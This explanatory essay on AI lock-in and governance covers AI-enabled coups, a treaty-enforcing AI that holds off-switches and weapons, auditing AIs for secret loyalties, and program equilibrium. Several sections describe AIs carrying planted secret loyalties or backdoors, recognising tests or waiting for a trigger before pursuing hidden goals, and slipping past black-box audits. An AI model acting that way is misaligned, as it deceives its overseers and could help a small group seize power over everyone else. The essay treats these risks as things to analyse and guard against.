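In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that an institution with uncontested military and economic dominance could probably survive for millions of years if it could make reliably loyal AIs. These AIs could do every essential job, so nobody could bring the institution down by going on strike. To stay dominant, it would need to keep others from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival of similar strength, or escaping to unclaimed parts of space.

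The institution could even assign an AI to watch each person, although Finnveden and colleagues think it would probably need much less surveillance. In 2022, renting hardware that may do as many calculations as a human brain cost about $10 an hour. Watching eight billion people around the clock would therefore have cost about $700 trillion a year, or roughly seven times world output. The price of computing has fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. A 300-fold fall would reduce the cost to about $2.3 trillion a year.

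This order resists outside defectors better than any of the others. A defector would be watched constantly and would start too far behind to catch up. The enforcer could stop it without anyone's help, so second-order free riders, who leave the work of enforcement to others, would not matter. The main technical doubt is whether the enforcer could be hacked, since one attack might cause worldwide damage if a single system controlled everything.

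### Why a dominant power must fear its own insiders

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain how AI could help a small group seize power from inside a government or company. In the past, plotters have needed soldiers and officials who could refuse to help. If a coup needs 20 officers and each has an independent 20% chance of refusing, the chance that all 20 obey is about 1%. If AIs have replaced the officers, a single person who controls the AIs may be able to carry out the coup alone.

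Davidson and colleagues describe three dangers. Leaders could openly make AIs loyal to themselves instead of to the institution. Somebody could secretly train an AI to serve one person while appearing to serve everyone, and that AI might pass its loyalty on to AIs it helps build. A small group could keep the most capable AIs to itself and use them to plan a coup or develop weapons. The proposed remedies include training AIs to refuse to help with coups, checking them for secret loyalties, and giving several parties access to the best systems.

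These dangers exist in every order, but in a multipolar one the plotters capture only one power, which the others can still resist. Bostrom points out that a badly run state may lose to its competitors, foreigners may intervene, and its people may emigrate or copy a more successful neighbour. A bad singleton faces none of these pressures.

Even a small yearly risk therefore adds up. If insiders have a 0.5% chance of capturing the dominant power each year and nobody can undo the capture, the total risk is 39% over 100 years and 92% over 500. To limit the total, the institution would have to keep reducing the yearly risk. If it halved that risk every 50 years, the total would never rise much above 39%.

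Finnveden and colleagues note that people might still be able to change a dominant institution's rules by voting. But this would work only if the AIs that controlled the weapons obeyed the result. Citizens who lost a vote unfairly could not turn to a foreign power, withhold essential work or move elsewhere. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might preserve many different societies within its territory. Those societies would be free only as long as the singleton allowed it, which is far from what an egalitarian order promises.

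Creating the dominant power is also a problem. If one state or company gains a decisive strategic advantage by racing, it has already committed the defection that the order was supposed to prevent. Rivals who see the attempt coming have strong reason to sabotage it.

### An AI that enforces the treaty

Several powers might build an enforcer together instead of choosing a ruler. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that parties with conflicting values could agree on a compromise, design an AI with that compromise as its goal, and give it the military power to enforce the deal. This could solve the commitment problem, because the AI would still uphold the deal after one party had become strong enough to break it.

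In Fearon's earlier example, A's chance of winning a war was about to rise from 30% to 70%, and at a discount factor of 0.7 no offer could prevent B from fighting first. If an AI could guarantee B a fixed share of the resource permanently, B would prefer that to war if its share were at least 64%, and A would prefer it if B's share were at most 76%. At a share of 70%, B gets 2.33 instead of the 2.13 it expects from war, and A gets 1 instead of 0.8, so A benefits from the enforcer even though it will later restrain A.

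But A will agree to this only while it is weak. Once its chance of winning reaches 70%, it would rather fight than leave B more than 36%. A treaty-enforcing AI could therefore preserve a roughly equal division of power much more easily than it could restore one.

An AI also has some advantages over human officials, who can take bribes, change their minds or die. Its owners can store exact copies of it in many places. Experience might gradually change its goals, but the owners could start a fresh copy of the original for each important decision. They could also present the facts differently to several copies and take a majority vote. If each of nine copies had an independent 5% chance of misjudging a case, the majority would be wrong in only about one in 30,000 cases.

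The AI would have to do everything a treaty's inspectors and punishers would do. It would need access to chip factories and large data centres, and control of off-switches or weapons that no party could block. Finnveden and colleagues think AI of roughly human ability could keep an institution stable, because the institution could ban more capable AI. This depends on the enforcer being dominant from the start. If it missed one secret project, it might later have to stop an AI much smarter than itself.

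### What the parties would have to check

Each party would need good evidence that the AI would treat it fairly in situations the treaty did not cover. The parties could test the AI in thousands of simulated crises, including some where their names were swapped to see whether its judgement changed. But passing such tests would not prove that the AI had no hidden goals, since it might recognise a test or wait for a particular signal before pursuing those goals.

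*AI Integrity* (2026) distinguishes sabotage, which damages an AI's abilities and is relatively easy to detect, from subversion, which includes backdoors and secret loyalties. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), testing models from outside caught few of the loyalties that researchers had planted, but monitoring the training data reliably identified the planted examples.

Weak tests would provide little reassurance. Suppose a state thinks there is a 20% chance that its rival has planted a secret loyalty. If testing would discover it 30% of the time, a clean result lowers that chance only to 15%. If testing would discover it 95% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance to about 1%.

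The parties would probably have to supervise the whole process, starting with the training data and computers. They would then have to make sure that the AI they installed was the one they had tested, and repeat the checks after every update. Majority voting among copies of the AI would not protect against a loyalty planted during training, because every copy would have it. Separate AIs built by rival teams would offer more protection, but they might disagree about a real breach. States without their own AI experts would have to trust somebody else's inspection, so they would not be equal members.

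### Programs that read each other

Perhaps the parties could do without a shared enforcer if their AIs could inspect one another. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, studied games in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before it chooses. The best-known example plays a single round of the prisoner's dilemma and follows one rule: *hold back if the other program is an exact copy of this one, and build otherwise.*

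With the payoffs from the start of this reference, two players who both submit this program get 3 each. If one submits anything else, the other's program builds, so the player who changed gets at most 1 and never the 5 for building alone. Neither can gain by changing, so holding back is an equilibrium even without later rounds. This matters in a race that might make later punishment impossible, because the response comes at the same time as the breach.

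As early as 1988, Howard wrote a program that could recognise an exact copy of itself, according to *Program equilibrium* by van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge. Tennenholtz's result also extends well beyond the prisoner's dilemma. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) explains that programs can support the same wide range of payoffs as the folk theorem, without repeated play.

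The exact-copy program is fragile, though. If two countries write slightly different versions, the programs don't match and both countries build. An extra space or a routine security update could have the same effect. Both countries building also remains an equilibrium, as *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) points out, so being able to read each other's programs does not guarantee restraint.

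Researchers have designed sturdier programs. One kind searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will hold back, and holds back if it finds one. Two such programs can cooperate even if their code differs. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a simpler program that resembles tit for tat. With a small probability ε, it holds back without checking. Otherwise, it simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's move.

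The small probability stops two of these programs from simulating each other forever. If ε is 5%, the chain of simulations ends after 20 programs on average, and both hold back. A program that always builds earns 1.2 against Oesterheld's program, compared with 3 for holding back. But the straightforward extension to three players fails because each program must simulate two others. At the same ε, each simulation starts 1.9 new ones on average, and the number can grow without limit.

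Real AIs would be much harder to read than these programs. A modern model consists of a huge number of learned values. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* observes that early writing on AI safety often assumed AIs would instead have elegant designs that other AIs could easily understand. To read another model of its own size in full, a model would have to take in far more than models usually handle. Each side would also have to know that the program it had read controlled the other's data centres, and that no second program was running elsewhere.

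Reliable commitments can also make conflict worse. The Center on Long-Term Risk warns in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* that AIs might lock in incompatible demands. If two powers each committed their AIs to accept no less than 60% of a resource before learning of the other's commitment, neither could back down. A jointly designed enforcer would avoid this, since the parties would have to agree on one set of terms before giving it any power.

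### Changing the treaty, or leaving it

The parties would also have to decide who could change the AI's instructions. If nobody could, the AI might enforce a mistake for ever. If a majority could, the majority might use the AI to rob the rest, as coalitions do in Jordan's pillage games.

Suppose ten members discover a serious mistake in the treaty and each has an independent 90% chance of voting to correct it. Requiring unanimity would allow the correction only 35% of the time. Requiring seven votes would allow it 99% of the time, but any seven members could then take everything from the other three. The treaty could protect some rights from ordinary amendments, including each member's vote and share of computing. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could be stable against everything except a few approved sources of change, such as democratic voting.

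A state could be free to leave the treaty, give up its benefits and govern itself as it liked, but the AI would still have to stop it from building a rival AI. Otherwise, any member could leave and begin racing. An expiry date would give all members a way out, but they would spend the last years preparing for the race that followed, for the same reason that cooperation unravels in a game with a known last round. They could instead vote on each extension ten years before the treaty ran out. As long as they kept renewing it, the AI would always have at least ten years left to enforce it. If a vote failed, everyone would have ten years' notice of the race.
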